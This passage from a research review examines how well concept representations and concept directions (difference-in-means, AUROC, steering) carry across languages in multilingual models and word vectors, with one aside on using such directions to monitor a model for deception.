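Holmström and colleagues checked this with probes that identified a text's language from its hidden state. In the layers where the measure was high, probes restricted to the leading components were right about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten languages. Probes that used only the remaining components were right 96 to 99% of the time. The models still encoded the language clearly, but in directions with so little variance that the measure had discarded them.

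The opposite error occurs with XGLM. Its variance is spread over hundreds or thousands of components, so the languages remain distinguishable in the reduced space. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03, the same as the largest OPT model, even though it had a higher ILO (0.44 against 0.15) and a higher transfer score (0.55 against 0.41).

The study attributes these failures to anisotropy and, for CKA, specifically to the common vector that makes all states point the same way. But CKA subtracts each dimension's average, which removes any common vector. A few directions with very large variance, as in the animal example, seem a more likely cause. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they compared layers of Qwen3-8B. Linear CKA showed layers 6 to 36 as one nearly uniform block, while two other measures showed structure within it.

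Profile scores could have the same problem, as the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "stone" showed for a single dimension. If two components hold 98% of the variance, the ranks of a hundred anchors may reflect very little of what the model encodes. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the number of components needed to reach 98% of the variance and the average cosine between random states, which would be equally useful alongside a profile score.

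### How far the result extends

Holmström and colleagues note that models in one family share their design, training data and tokeniser, so the effective sample for comparing families is closer to five than to 21. They add that the results may not hold for languages like Swahili, because the ten languages tested are all well represented in training data and three are Romance. The ranking of metrics may also differ for models such as XLM-R, because all the models tested generate text from left to right.

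Transfer is also an imperfect criterion, because it depends on the task format, shared vocabulary and how much of each language a model saw in training. Judging metrics by transfer may favor ILO, since ILO measures the local mixing of languages and transfer may depend on that mixing. The researchers recommend ILO as the metric that held up under their controls, "not as a validated measure of sharing".

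Tests on other languages and models agree about CKA but not about which measure is best. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* used 12 African languages, three models of the XLM-R type and 816 training runs. Within each model and task, it correlated the similarity of two languages with the transfer between them. The average correlation was 0.41 for the cosine gap, 0.40 for retrieval and 0.10 for CKA. For the task of recognising names in text, the correlation for the cosine gap was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model, but −0.18 when the study pooled all three. The test within families is so important because pooling can reverse a correlation in this way.

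*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 variants of alignment scores on 44 languages. For reading comprehension, the best variant's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across six models. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest of many correlations. ANC was the best metric for four models and retrieval for two. The results also depended on how a sentence was turned into one vector, and no single method was best for every model.

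Raising a similarity score may not improve transfer, even if the two are highly correlated. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* trained XLM-R models to align four language pairs more closely. Alignment metrics did not reliably predict whether this would help or harm performance. One reason may be that training for alignment and training for the task often pushed the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

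### Has anyone tested a rank-based score for single items?

Neither the 27 variants nor the four metrics used to compare 21 models include a rank correlation between languages. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no study that tests a rank-based score for single items against transfer or any similar criterion. Wang and colleagues use Spearman's rho, but to score language pairs and vocabulary domains rather than individual words.

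The closest measure is in *Can you map it to English?* (2025), which classifies each test question as aligned or not. A question is aligned if the English text with the right answer is closer to its translation than to the translated text with any wrong answer. The study then tests whether aligned questions are more common among those where the model's ability carries over to the other language than among those where it doesn't. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* cites this study as cautioning that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, and often fails to predict the result for a single example.

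*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) makes the one direct comparison of ranks with values, although it compares parts of a model rather than items. It used activation patching to measure how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributes to verb agreement, then correlated these contributions between languages. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity gave stable results, while Spearman's rho was noisier and separated strong from weak overlap less well. This is probably because most heads contribute almost nothing, so their order is close to random, but ranks give that order as much weight as the order of the few heads that matter. A profile score with many remote anchors has the same weakness.

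A proper test of the profile score would check whether low-scoring items are the ones that a probe trained on English misclassifies in Swahili, after controlling for word frequency and token count. CKA's weak record suggests the relationship would be modest, because CKA and the profile score both ignore shifts and rotations that can make such a probe fail.

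## Which concepts keep their relations to other concepts across languages?

Some of the best evidence on individual concepts comes from word vectors that researchers trained separately on text in each language. With these vectors, a low rank correlation for a concept reflects differences in how people write in the two languages, plus noise, so the correlations are a useful baseline for judging a multilingual model.

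### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) scored 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from ten families, using fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. Their score is the neighbour correlation, the variant of the profile score that takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours as anchors and uses Pearson's coefficient. To compare English "beautiful" with French "beau", they correlated the similarities of "beautiful" to its neighbours with the similarities of "beau" to the French translations of those neighbours. They then did the same starting from the neighbours of "beau" and averaged the two correlations. The nearest neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The similarities of their French translations to "beau"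 are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20, which lowers the correlation. A meaning's overall score is the average over all language pairs with the necessary data.

| Meaning | Average score |
|---|---|
| numbers, units of time, close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

When Thompson and colleagues applied the method to two sets of English vectors from different corpora, the average score was only 0.53, so the scores across languages are not as low as they look. Within English, "thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" scored 0. Compared with the English average, 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high, although the comparison is rough because the highest score one can expect differs from word to word. Number words can score above 0.53 across languages because their scores within English are also much higher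 than average.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores of numbers and kinship words to the internal structure of these domains. Close relatives, for example, differ mainly by gender and generation. However, the 100 neighbours of "five" probably include many other numbers and many unrelated words, and this division alone could produce a high correlation, as it did for the fruits and weapons in the earlier example.

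However, the scores also reflect finer differences. Some Danish number words preserve an old system based on twenty. "Tres" (sixty) comes from three times twenty, and "halvfjerds" (seventy) from three and a half times twenty. These words align slightly less well with other languages than the other Danish number words. Words for one and two score lower than other numerals, probably because many languages also use them as grammatical markers. Across the whole list, verbs, conjunctions and prepositions are the least aligned parts of speech.

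The scores correlate weakly with human ratings of how similar the translations are. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs, so a score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings from word to word. Averaging the Dutch–English scores and ratings within 15 domains raised the correlation to 0.60. Karidi and colleagues, who extended the method to mBERT, likewise found that scores from their variants agreed much more closely for domains than for single words. The scores therefore support the broad contrast between numbers and verbs much better than the claim that "dog" is more stable than "water".

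The low scores follow a pattern that noise can't fully explain. Languages whose speakers share more cultural traits had better aligned vocabularies, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geographic distance and the history of the languages. Together, culture, history and geography accounted for 36% of the variation in alignment between languages. The relation with culture was strongest for food and drink, time, animals and the body, and there was no reliable relation for motion, basic actions, emotion or cognition. Some of the disagreement about food words therefore probably reflects real differences in what people write about food, as it may for "pig" in English and Arabic.

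### Much lower agreement inside two multilingual encoders

Wang and colleagues instead compared hidden states from two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R-large, which process a whole text at once rather than generating it from left to right. They used 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each of the 3,240 language pairs, they applied RSA to the 19,110 distances between concepts.

Wang and colleagues report an average dissimilarity (1 − ρ) of 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R-large, so the rank correlations averaged only about 0.09 and 0.07. Suppose "dog" is closer to "fish" than to "stone" in one language. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 means that such an order also holds in another language about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

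The study also divided the concepts into four domains. The next table converts the dissimilarities into rank correlations.

| Domain | Examples | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural | numbers, colours, "big", "cut", "wash" | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Grammar and function | "this", "who", "many" | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Biological core | body parts, relatives, "eat", "sleep" | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nature and motion | animals, plants, "river", "walk" | 0.08 | 0.02 |

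All eight values are above chance. Wang and colleagues shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times, and in every domain the real labels gave more agreement than any shuffle. But each value is an average over 3,240 language pairs, so the shuffled averages stay very close to zero and even a value of 0.02 is clearly above chance. The test therefore doesn't show that the agreement is large enough to matter.

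Separately trained vectors agree much better. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,016 concepts in 53 languages, again with fastText. It described each concept by its distances to a set of anchors and correlated these descriptions between languages. The closest of its methods to RSA used the whole vocabulary as anchors. With this method, the average Fisher-transformed correlation was 0.42, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.40.

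The two studies use different concepts, coefficients and samples of languages, though both samples include languages as different as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The 0.40 may also be somewhat inflated, since Wang and colleagues centred their vectors and Fu and colleagues don't describe doing so. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute mainly to the languages. If differences in how people use words across languages explained the 0.09, separately trained vectors wouldn't reach anything near 0.40. Much of the low agreement probably comes from the encoders or from how Fu and colleagues used them.

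Wang and colleagues took their vectors from the last layer, where an encoder's states are closely tied to predicting particular tokens. They also report results for every layer of mBERT, but only for two domains. For socio-cultural concepts, the correlation was 0.17 at layers 6 and 7, compared with 0.13 at the last layer. For grammar and function, it peaked at 0.14 at layer 4, compared with 0.11 at the last layer. Using a better layer would therefore raise the correlations, but they would still be weak.

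The correlation for socio-cultural concepts was 0.14 at the embedding layer and no higher at the last layer, twelve layers later.

**Isolated words.** The encoders learned from running text but received each word on its own. A single word, such as "chat" or "hét", may not identify its language or its sense. Context before or after the word would help, since encoders process a whole sentence at once.

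When a word was split into several tokens, the study averaged their states. In languages with little training text, these tokens may be short fragments that contain little information about the word. Wang and colleagues left out Javanese because more than half of its words had identical vectors, and they dropped 11 concepts because each had an all-zero vector in at least one language. The remaining languages may have milder versions of the same problem.

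mBERT and XLM-R-large date from around 2019 and are small by current standards. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) found that larger language models had very good linear alignment between corresponding concepts in different languages. This suggests that newer models might do better on RSA too, but it is not direct evidence, because a linear map can match two languages even if the distances between their concepts differ.

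Differences in translation must also lower the scores, since independent wordlists often contain different words for the same concept. Measuring how much each of these factors contributes would require varying them one at a time. The most informative test would keep the 196 concepts and 81 languages but put the words in sentences and use the middle layers of a current model.

### What the two encoders can tell us about languages

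If the scores mainly measured differences between languages, both encoders should rank language pairs similarly. The rank correlation between the encoders' dissimilarities was 0.57 for all concepts together and 0.53 for socio-cultural concepts, but only 0.21 for nature and motion and 0.17 for grammar and function. The ranking of language pairs on concepts such as rivers and animals therefore depends mostly on the choice of encoder, so these results are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

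Even where the encoders agree, their agreement could come from spelling. Wang and colleagues found more disagreement between less closely related languages in all four domains and with both encoders. They measured relatedness by the forms of basic words, but the encoders also receive those forms as input, and related languages share many of them. For example, the word for dog is "hund" in both Danish and Norwegian. Two languages with many such words will have similar relations between concepts whatever the encoder has learned about meaning.

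The results by layer support this explanation. For socio-cultural concepts in mBERT, an increase of one standard deviation in distance between languages was associated with an increase in dissimilarity of 0.030 at the embedding layer and 0.026 at the last layer. The relation was therefore fully present at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up the tokens.

There is stronger evidence that socio-cultural concepts agree more across languages than concepts of nature and motion. This difference appears in both encoders and holds under a different grouping of the concepts. When Wang and colleagues drew equally many concepts from each domain in mBERT, socio-cultural concepts had the higher agreement in 90% of samples under one grouping and 96% under the other. The order of all four domains was the same in only about a third of the samples.

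But the label "socio-cultural" is misleading, because the domain contains few concepts that people would normally call social or cultural. Its numbers, colours and many pairs of opposites, such as "big" and "small" or "long" and "short", have an obvious internal structure. The result therefore fits the finding of Thompson and colleagues that number words align well and many words for natural things do not. It is not evidence for or against their finding on kinship, because "mother" and "father" belong to the biological core.

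Wang and colleagues also computed a centred cosine between translations for each concept, which is not a relational score. Concepts with more common English words had more similar vectors across languages. After they controlled for frequency, neither nature and motion concepts nor socio-cultural concepts differed clearly from biological ones in either encoder. Domains can therefore differ in how well they preserve relations even when they don't clearly differ in how close words are to their translations.

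Thompson and colleagues found that meanings with higher alignment tend to keep the same word for longer, and Karidi and colleagues found the same tendency with mBERT. *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (Rama, Beinborn and Eger, 2020) found the opposite using the average similarity of a concept's mBERT vectors across languages, with higher similarity for words that languages replace more readily. The difference may arise because average similarity depends on the shift between languages and on shared spelling as well as on meaning, so it needn't agree with a score based on neighbours. The result is a reason not to treat a model's similarity scores as a measure of how stable words have been historically.

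### Near and distant relations

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concepts keep their relations to close neighbours better than their relations to remote concepts across 35 languages. They trained word vectors on each language's Wikipedia, grouped the words into clusters such as food or religion, and correlated the distances across languages. Distances within a cluster, such as that between "earth" and "sun", correlated more strongly than distances between clusters, such as that between words for astronomy and words for religion.

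With ten clusters, the average difference between the two correlations was 0.038. This difference was small but consistent across language pairs, and it grew when Lewis and colleagues divided the words into more clusters. The range of distances is unlikely to explain it, because distances within a cluster vary less, which would normally lower their correlation.

Lewis and colleagues also used a second dataset that needed no translation, because every group wrote in English. It contained 38,500 essays that learners of English had written for a language test, with equal numbers from speakers of 35 native languages. They trained a separate set of English word vectors on each group's essays and compared the groups. The difference between near and distant relations was 0.058, slightly larger than in the Wikipedia data. Each group had only about 1,100 short essays, which is very little text for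 training word vectors, but noise alone seems unlikely to produce the same pattern in two such different datasets.

At first sight, Fu and colleagues found the opposite. They tried four sets of anchors on the same fastText vectors:

| Anchors | Average Fisher-transformed correlation | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 broad qualities, such as colour, smell, number and emotion | 0.63 | 0.56 |
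| The whole vocabulary | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 common descriptive words | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| The concept's 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Agreement between languages was lower among near neighbours than across the whole vocabulary. The whole vocabulary includes both near and distant words, and "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "Sunday" in every language, which raises the correlation. Lewis and colleagues removed this effect by analysing distances within clusters separately from distances between clusters. The two results are therefore compatible. Agreement is highest on which words are near and which are far, lower on the exact order among near neighbours, and lowest on the order among distant groups.

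The 13 broad qualities gave the highest agreement. For each quality, Fu and colleagues averaged a concept's distances to several anchor words, such as "red" and "blue" for colour. Averaging reduces noise, so grouping any anchors should improve agreement somewhat. To test whether this alone explained the result, they grouped 100 randomly chosen words into 13 sets and repeated this 10,000 times. Only about 0.5% of these random groupings did as well as the 13 qualities, so the choice of qualities also contributed. A concept's relation to broad qualities can therefore be fairly stable even if its exact neighbours change between languages.

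Fu and colleagues also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on the same 13 qualities. A component common to all participants accounted for 66% of the variation in how similar their ratings were, while language-specific differences accounted for only 4%. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since anyone will connect "red" with colour rather than smell. The evidence is about people rather than text or models, but it gives little reason to expect the near absence of agreement that Wang and colleagues found in the two encoders.

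The remaining differences between languages were related to climate in both the word vectors and the ratings. In the word vectors, the relation held after Fu and colleagues controlled for geographic distance, cultural distance and language history. The evidence is only correlational, and the ratings come from just 28 language pairs.

### Are concrete concepts more stable than abstract ones?

People in every culture can see and touch water, while a concept such as mercy depends more on language and tradition. One might therefore expect concrete concepts to be more stable. Four studies reach three different conclusions:

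| Study | What it compares | More stable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | a word's similarities to its 100 nearest neighbours, in separately trained vectors | no difference |
| Lewis and colleagues | distances among words of similar concreteness, in separately trained vectors | concrete |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) | whether translating a word leads back to the same English concept | concrete |
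| Peng and Søgaard | how well vectors in language models align across languages | abstract |

In the first study, Thompson and colleagues had enough data to rule out all but a very weak relation between concreteness and their measure. They report t = −0.98 for the effect of concreteness. If each of their roughly 1,000 meanings counted once, this would correspond to a correlation of about −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.03.

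Lewis and colleagues divided a random sample of 10,000 words into ten groups by concreteness, as rated by English speakers. Within each group, they correlated the distances between words across languages. More concrete groups had higher average agreement, and the correlation between concreteness and agreement was 0.82 in the Wikipedia data and 0.78 in the essays. Each of these correlations is based on only ten group averages, which hide the variation between individual words, so concreteness may predict the stability of a single word much less well.

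These two studies come closest to a real conflict because they use the same kind of vector. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of words and comparisons, since Thompson and colleagues used a fixed word list and compared each word only with its near neighbours. The choice of comparisons could matter because concrete words fall into clear groups, such as foods, animals and body parts, and across languages two animals are more alike than an animal and a food. This consistency raises the correlation when all concrete words are compared with one another, but most of that advantage disappears among a word's near neighbours. If this explanation is right, concrete words are grouped more consistently across languages, but their order of similarity within each group is no more stable.

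Unequal measurement quality could also explain the relation. Lewis and colleagues translated single words with Google Translate, which is more likely to give an unsuitable word for "justice" than for "bread". The essays avoid this problem and still show the relation, so translation can't be the whole explanation. But vectors for abstract words could also be less reliable within each language. Comparing two English corpora at each level of concreteness would test this.

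The third study in the table, *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, doesn't use word vectors. Liu and colleagues worked with Bible translations, in which every verse has a counterpart in the other languages. They began with an English concept, such as "hair", and searched the Yoruba verses for the string most strongly associated with it, which is "irun". They then searched for the English words most strongly associated with "irun". Here the result was "hair" and "wool", because Yoruba uses one word for both. The stability of a concept is

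stability = links that lead back to the concept / all links from the concept

where the links run from the English concept to verses in all the other languages.

The study tested whether concreteness predicted a stability of at least 0.6, using 69 concepts that were clearly concrete or clearly abstract. The prediction was correct for 71% of them. The published precision and recall imply that 30 of the 46 concrete concepts were stable, compared with 4 of the 23 abstract ones. The difference is large, but the sample is small, and the abstract concepts come from a religious text, where words such as "mercy" and "faith" may have been unusually hard to translate.

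Many concrete concepts were unstable too, usually because languages extend their words to related meanings. Words for "moon" often also mean "month", words for "ear" are connected with hearing, and words for "mouth" may also mean "entrance". Even "bird", which Liu and colleagues describe as stable, matched a word one-to-one in only 687 of the 1,331 languages a linguist checked. In another 579, the word also covered a closely related meaning, such as a particular kind of bird.

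This doesn't contradict the finding of Thompson and colleagues. A word can have exactly one translation and still occur in different contexts in the two languages. A word with more than one translation can also occur in similar contexts in both, if people rarely use its second meaning. Thompson and colleagues also built an alignment measure from the meanings that languages combine in one word. Their measure based on neighbours explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings as this one did. The alignment measure built from combined meanings differs from Liu and colleagues' measure, but both depend on how languages divide meanings among words, which is different from how people use those words.

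Peng and Søgaard's finding that abstract concepts align better than concrete ones concerns language models, so it can't settle which concepts are more stable in the languages themselves. Concrete words may align less well for other reasons. They include many rare names for animals, plants and tools, which may seldom appear in a model's training data for some languages and may be split into several tokens. They also have close competitors, so a test that requires the model's vector for "axe" to be nearer to its own translation than to the translation of "hatchet" may be harder for concrete words even when their general position is right. Both explanations are speculative, but matching concrete and abstract words for frequency, number of tokens and distance to the nearest competitor would test them.

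The four results can therefore all be true. Concrete concepts seem more likely to have one-to-one translations, and their broad groupings may be more stable in text. There is no good evidence that their exact neighbourhoods are more stable, and in language models they can be less stable. Anyone who claims that concrete concepts are more stable should specify which of these they mean.

It is still hard to tell from this evidence which concepts keep their relations to other concepts across languages in current models. Thompson, Lewis, Fu and their colleagues used vectors that ignore context, and the relational scores of Wang, Karidi and their colleagues for multilingual models come from encoders. To learn whether a newer model treats concrete and abstract concepts differently, one could compute profile scores for the same words and anchors in both the model and separately trained vectors. If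 abstract words scored lower in both, the difference would probably come from how people use them. If they scored lower only in the model, its training or tokenisation would be a more likely cause.

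## Does a concept direction found in one language work in another?

A developer who monitors a model for deception usually has one direction, built from English texts, and wants it to detect deceptive texts in Russian too. Stable relations among concepts don't guarantee that it will, since the Swahili animals kept their relations even though they were rotated. Researchers therefore test directions separately from relations, but their tests measure different things, and a direction can pass one and fail another.

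### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

The usual method, subtracting one average hidden state from another, is called difference-in-means:

direction = average state over texts with the concept − average state over texts with its opposite

Scherbakov and colleagues built their 1,036 concept vectors from stories written by two language models. For each concept and its opposite, such as admitting an error and hiding it, the models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in ten genres and in English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. The researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each story and averaged the hidden states over the rest.

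The choice of opposite matters as much as the concept. Most emotions are negative, so a direction for calm built against the average of many other emotions would mainly run from negative to positive rather than from anxious to calm. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore gave each concept one named opposite. The generator also wrote both stories in each pair from the same setup, so the subtraction largely cancels out the characters and situation.

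Taking the difference between the average honest and deceptive states also removes a constant shift between languages. If every Swahili state equals its English counterpart plus a fixed vector, that vector is in both Swahili averages and cancels when they are subtracted, so the English and Swahili directions are identical. The shift cancels only if the honest and deceptive texts have the same mix of languages. If most of the honest texts were English and most of the deceptive ones Swahili, the direction would partly separate English from Swahili.

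### Cosine, classification and order

One test is to build a direction separately in each language and compute the cosine between the two. Another is to apply one language's direction to texts in the other and check how well it separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Many studies report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept falls further along the direction than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the texts, so a value of 1 doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on English texts will work in Swahili.

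The ordering score, by contrast, compares the full order of translated items. Suppose eight words have these positions on a danger direction, and the harmless words have the same average as the dangerous words on every other dimension.

| Word | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| pillow | 1 | 2 |
| book | 2 | 4 |
| cup | 3 | 1 |
| spoon | 4 | 3 |
| knife | 7 | 10 |
| axe | 8 | 8 |
| gun | 9 | 9 |
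| bomb | 10 | 7 |

In both languages, the harmless words average 2.5 and the dangerous ones 8.5, so difference-in-means gives the same direction, with a cosine of 1. Every dangerous word lies above every harmless one, so AUROC is also 1. But the ordering score is only 0.67, and among the four dangerous words it is −0.8. Someone who reviewed the Swahili items from most to least dangerous would see the knife first and the bomb last of the four dangerous words.

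The gap between the groups raises the ordering score here, as it did for the fruits and weapons. If a direction perfectly separates two groups of equal size in both languages, the score over all items can't fall below 0.5, and it averages at least 0.75 even when the order within each group is random. So a near-perfect AUROC in both languages implies a fairly high ordering score.

AUROC is also insensitive to the angle between directions. Suppose that the states within each group follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and that a language's own direction reaches an AUROC of 0.999. Another direction, at cosine c to that one, then reaches

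AUROC = Φ(3.09 · c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(3.09) = 0.999.

| Cosine with the language's own direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.87 | 0.996 |
| 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 0.16 | 0.69 |

These figures are only a guide, because real hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. Still, when the two groups are far apart, a direction can differ quite a bit from the best one and classify almost as well. The order of texts within a group changes more. Under the same assumptions, the positions of one group's texts on the two directions have a Pearson correlation equal to the cosine between the directions, so at a cosine of 0.87 the order changes noticeably even though the classification barely does.

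### How many texts a direction needs

A direction built from few texts can classify well and still be mostly noise. Scherbakov and colleagues drew separate samples of stories from the same five-language pool, built a direction from each sample, and compared the directions. The ranges below cover the medians over the concept pairs in three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two separately built directions |
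|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A simple model of sampling error fits these numbers. If the squared length of the error, relative to the true direction, is s/N for N stories per side, the expected cosine is about

cosine = 1 / (1 + s/N)

A cosine of 0.92 at 128 stories gives an s of about 11, which predicts a cosine of 0.42 at eight stories, within the observed range. So if someone built an English and a Swahili direction from eight texts per side and found a cosine of 0.4, the model could still be using exactly the same direction for both languages, because eight texts may be too few to produce a higher cosine.

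Matching the stories improved agreement about as much as using four times as many stories. The samples in the table drew the two sides independently. When the researchers instead kept each story with its partner from the same setup, samples of 250 per side agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, which corresponds to an s of about 2.8. With 500 matched stories per side, the agreement was 0.994 to 0.995.

### Leaving out a language

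To test transfer, Scherbakov and colleagues built each direction from four of the five languages and used it to classify the stories in the one they left out. They did the same for genres and for the two models that wrote the stories. They also took the cosine between each direction and one built only from the group they left out.

| Left out | AUROC on the group left out | Cosine with that group's own direction |
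|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two story generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The figures are again medians, with the range across the three models. A direction found in the other languages classified a language's stories as well as that language's own direction did. When both directions used 150 stories per side, the median difference in AUROC was 0.000. Changing the language also rotated the directions less than changing the genre or the generator did.

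Noise explains little of the gap between a cosine of 0.95 and 1. Each language has 200 stories per side, and the other four have 800 combined. If all five languages shared one direction, and single languages were about as noisy as the mixture, the sampling model would predict a cosine of about 0.99. The directions therefore seem to differ slightly between languages.

Whether a cosine of 0.95 between languages is high depends on how similar the directions for different concepts are. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth (against coldness) has a median cosine of only 0.16 with the other concepts, so the difference between languages is small next to the difference between typical concepts. But the same direction has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy (against indifference), while the median between languages in that model is 0.948. An English direction for warmth could therefore be about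 as close to the Russian direction for empathy as to the Russian one for warmth. A retrieval test could settle this by checking whether the nearest of the 1,036 Russian directions is the one for the same concept. High AUROC can't settle it, because the empathy direction would probably separate warm stories from cold ones as well.

The result doesn't show that an English probe will work in every language. Each direction came from four languages together, which averages out some of their differences, so a direction from English alone might do worse. All five languages have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Swahili. The stories in the held-out language were also synthetic, written by the same two models from the same one-sentence descriptions as the stories used to find the direction.

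The stories are also easy to tell apart by their wording. Of the 200 English stories about admitting an error, 39 contain "sorry", compared with none of the 200 about hiding one. A classifier that used only word and word-pair frequencies, with no language model, separated the two sides of the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. English word counts can't classify Russian stories, but if the model represents "sorry" and its Russian translation alike, a direction that mainly tracks apologies would transfer to Russian without tracking the admission of errors itself.

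Scherbakov and colleagues tested part of this explanation in Qwen3-8B. For ten concept pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive English words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the directions. Eight of the ten rebuilt directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were lower, at 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". The most distinctive words therefore don't account for most of the directions, although many weaker differences in vocabulary remain.

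They also searched for each concept in 128,000 real chats and 128,000 passages of web text. A language model judge confirmed the concept, or its opposite, in about half of the top-ranked candidates. This is evidence that the directions also track their concepts outside synthetic stories, but the test didn't compare languages.

Mandarin differed consistently from the other four languages. The researchers subtracted the representations of the two stories in each matched pair and checked whether they could identify the language from the difference. Mandarin differences could be separated from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.942 in Qwen3-8B, 0.979 in Llama and 0.990 in gemma. In Qwen3-8B this was already possible at the embedding layer, so some of the effect comes from the tokens themselves. The average offset was small, 9 to 12% of the length of the concept direction.

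The 12% offset is hard to reconcile with the cosines above. It would leave the Mandarin direction at a cosine of at least 0.99 with the others, but the median across languages is about 0.95. The two analyses may have used different layers, but neither number should count as a precise measure of how far languages differ.

### Steering in seven languages

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states while it writes. If a direction represents the same concept in every language, adding the humour direction should make the model's answers funnier in Korean as well as in English. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B with 20 concept pairs and three everyday prompts in seven languages, the original five plus Korean and Arabic. A judge rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2.

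| Prompt language | Concept expression at strengths 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 | Share of the answer in a foreign script |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0.28, 0.10, 0.10 | 0%, 0%, 6% |
| Mandarin | 0.30, 0.07, 0.10 | 4%, 42%, 39% |
| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 0.24, 0.09, 0.10 | 3%, 61%, 75% |

The ratings are equally poor in the group that includes English, so they are not evidence that the directions fail to transfer. They are probably poor because the steering was too strong. This experiment measured strength on a scale 10 to 16 times larger than the one in the study's main steering tests, so even its weakest setting was two to three times as strong as the strongest setting in those tests. In the main tests, the same model scored 1.24 out of 2 on a combined measure of expression, relevance and fluency.

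At strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, all the credit for expression came from one pair, "uses first-person", for which the model just repeated "I". The model abandoned the script of Korean or Russian prompts far more readily than the Latin alphabet, but this difference between languages reflects how its output breaks down more than it reflects the concepts. A useful test would repeat the experiment at the strengths that worked in the main tests.

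Passing each direction through the model's output layer gives better evidence for languages outside the corpus, because it shows which tokens the direction makes more likely. The cooperation direction made the Korean "hamkke" (together) and the Japanese "o-tagai" (mutually) more likely, although none of the stories were in Korean or Japanese. In Qwen3-8B, 376 of the 1,036 directions made a token in a script absent from the stories more likely, and for 144 of them the researchers found tokens specific to the concept.

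### Much lower cosines for valence

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports far weaker agreement for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The cosine similarity was 0.47 between the English and Spanish axes, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and only 0.16 between English and French. The appendix that gives these figures doesn't name the model.

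They wrote one short story for each of nine emotional states, including joy, anger and a neutral one, and had a language model produce 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the last token's hidden states at the next-to-last layer for each emotion, then used the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence axis, rather than a difference in means. In Qwen3-4B, the English axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, although they used no reviews to build it.

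The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which need not be valence in every language. Across 14 models, it accounted for only 41 to 58% of the variation among the nine averages. If the second component accounts for nearly as much variation, a small change in the averages can greatly change the direction of the first. Defining valence as an explicit contrast, such as joy and amusement minus sadness and anger, would avoid this problem.

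The choice of layer and token may also matter. Near the end of the network, the state at the last token has to encode a prediction of the next word, which will be in the language of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over many tokens and used layers nearer the middle.

Radwan and colleagues also translated the nine stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, built an axis from each translation, and applied it to English film reviews. With Qwen3-4B, these axes did no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to the model's bias towards English. With mT0-base, a much smaller model trained for many languages, every translated axis did better than the English one.

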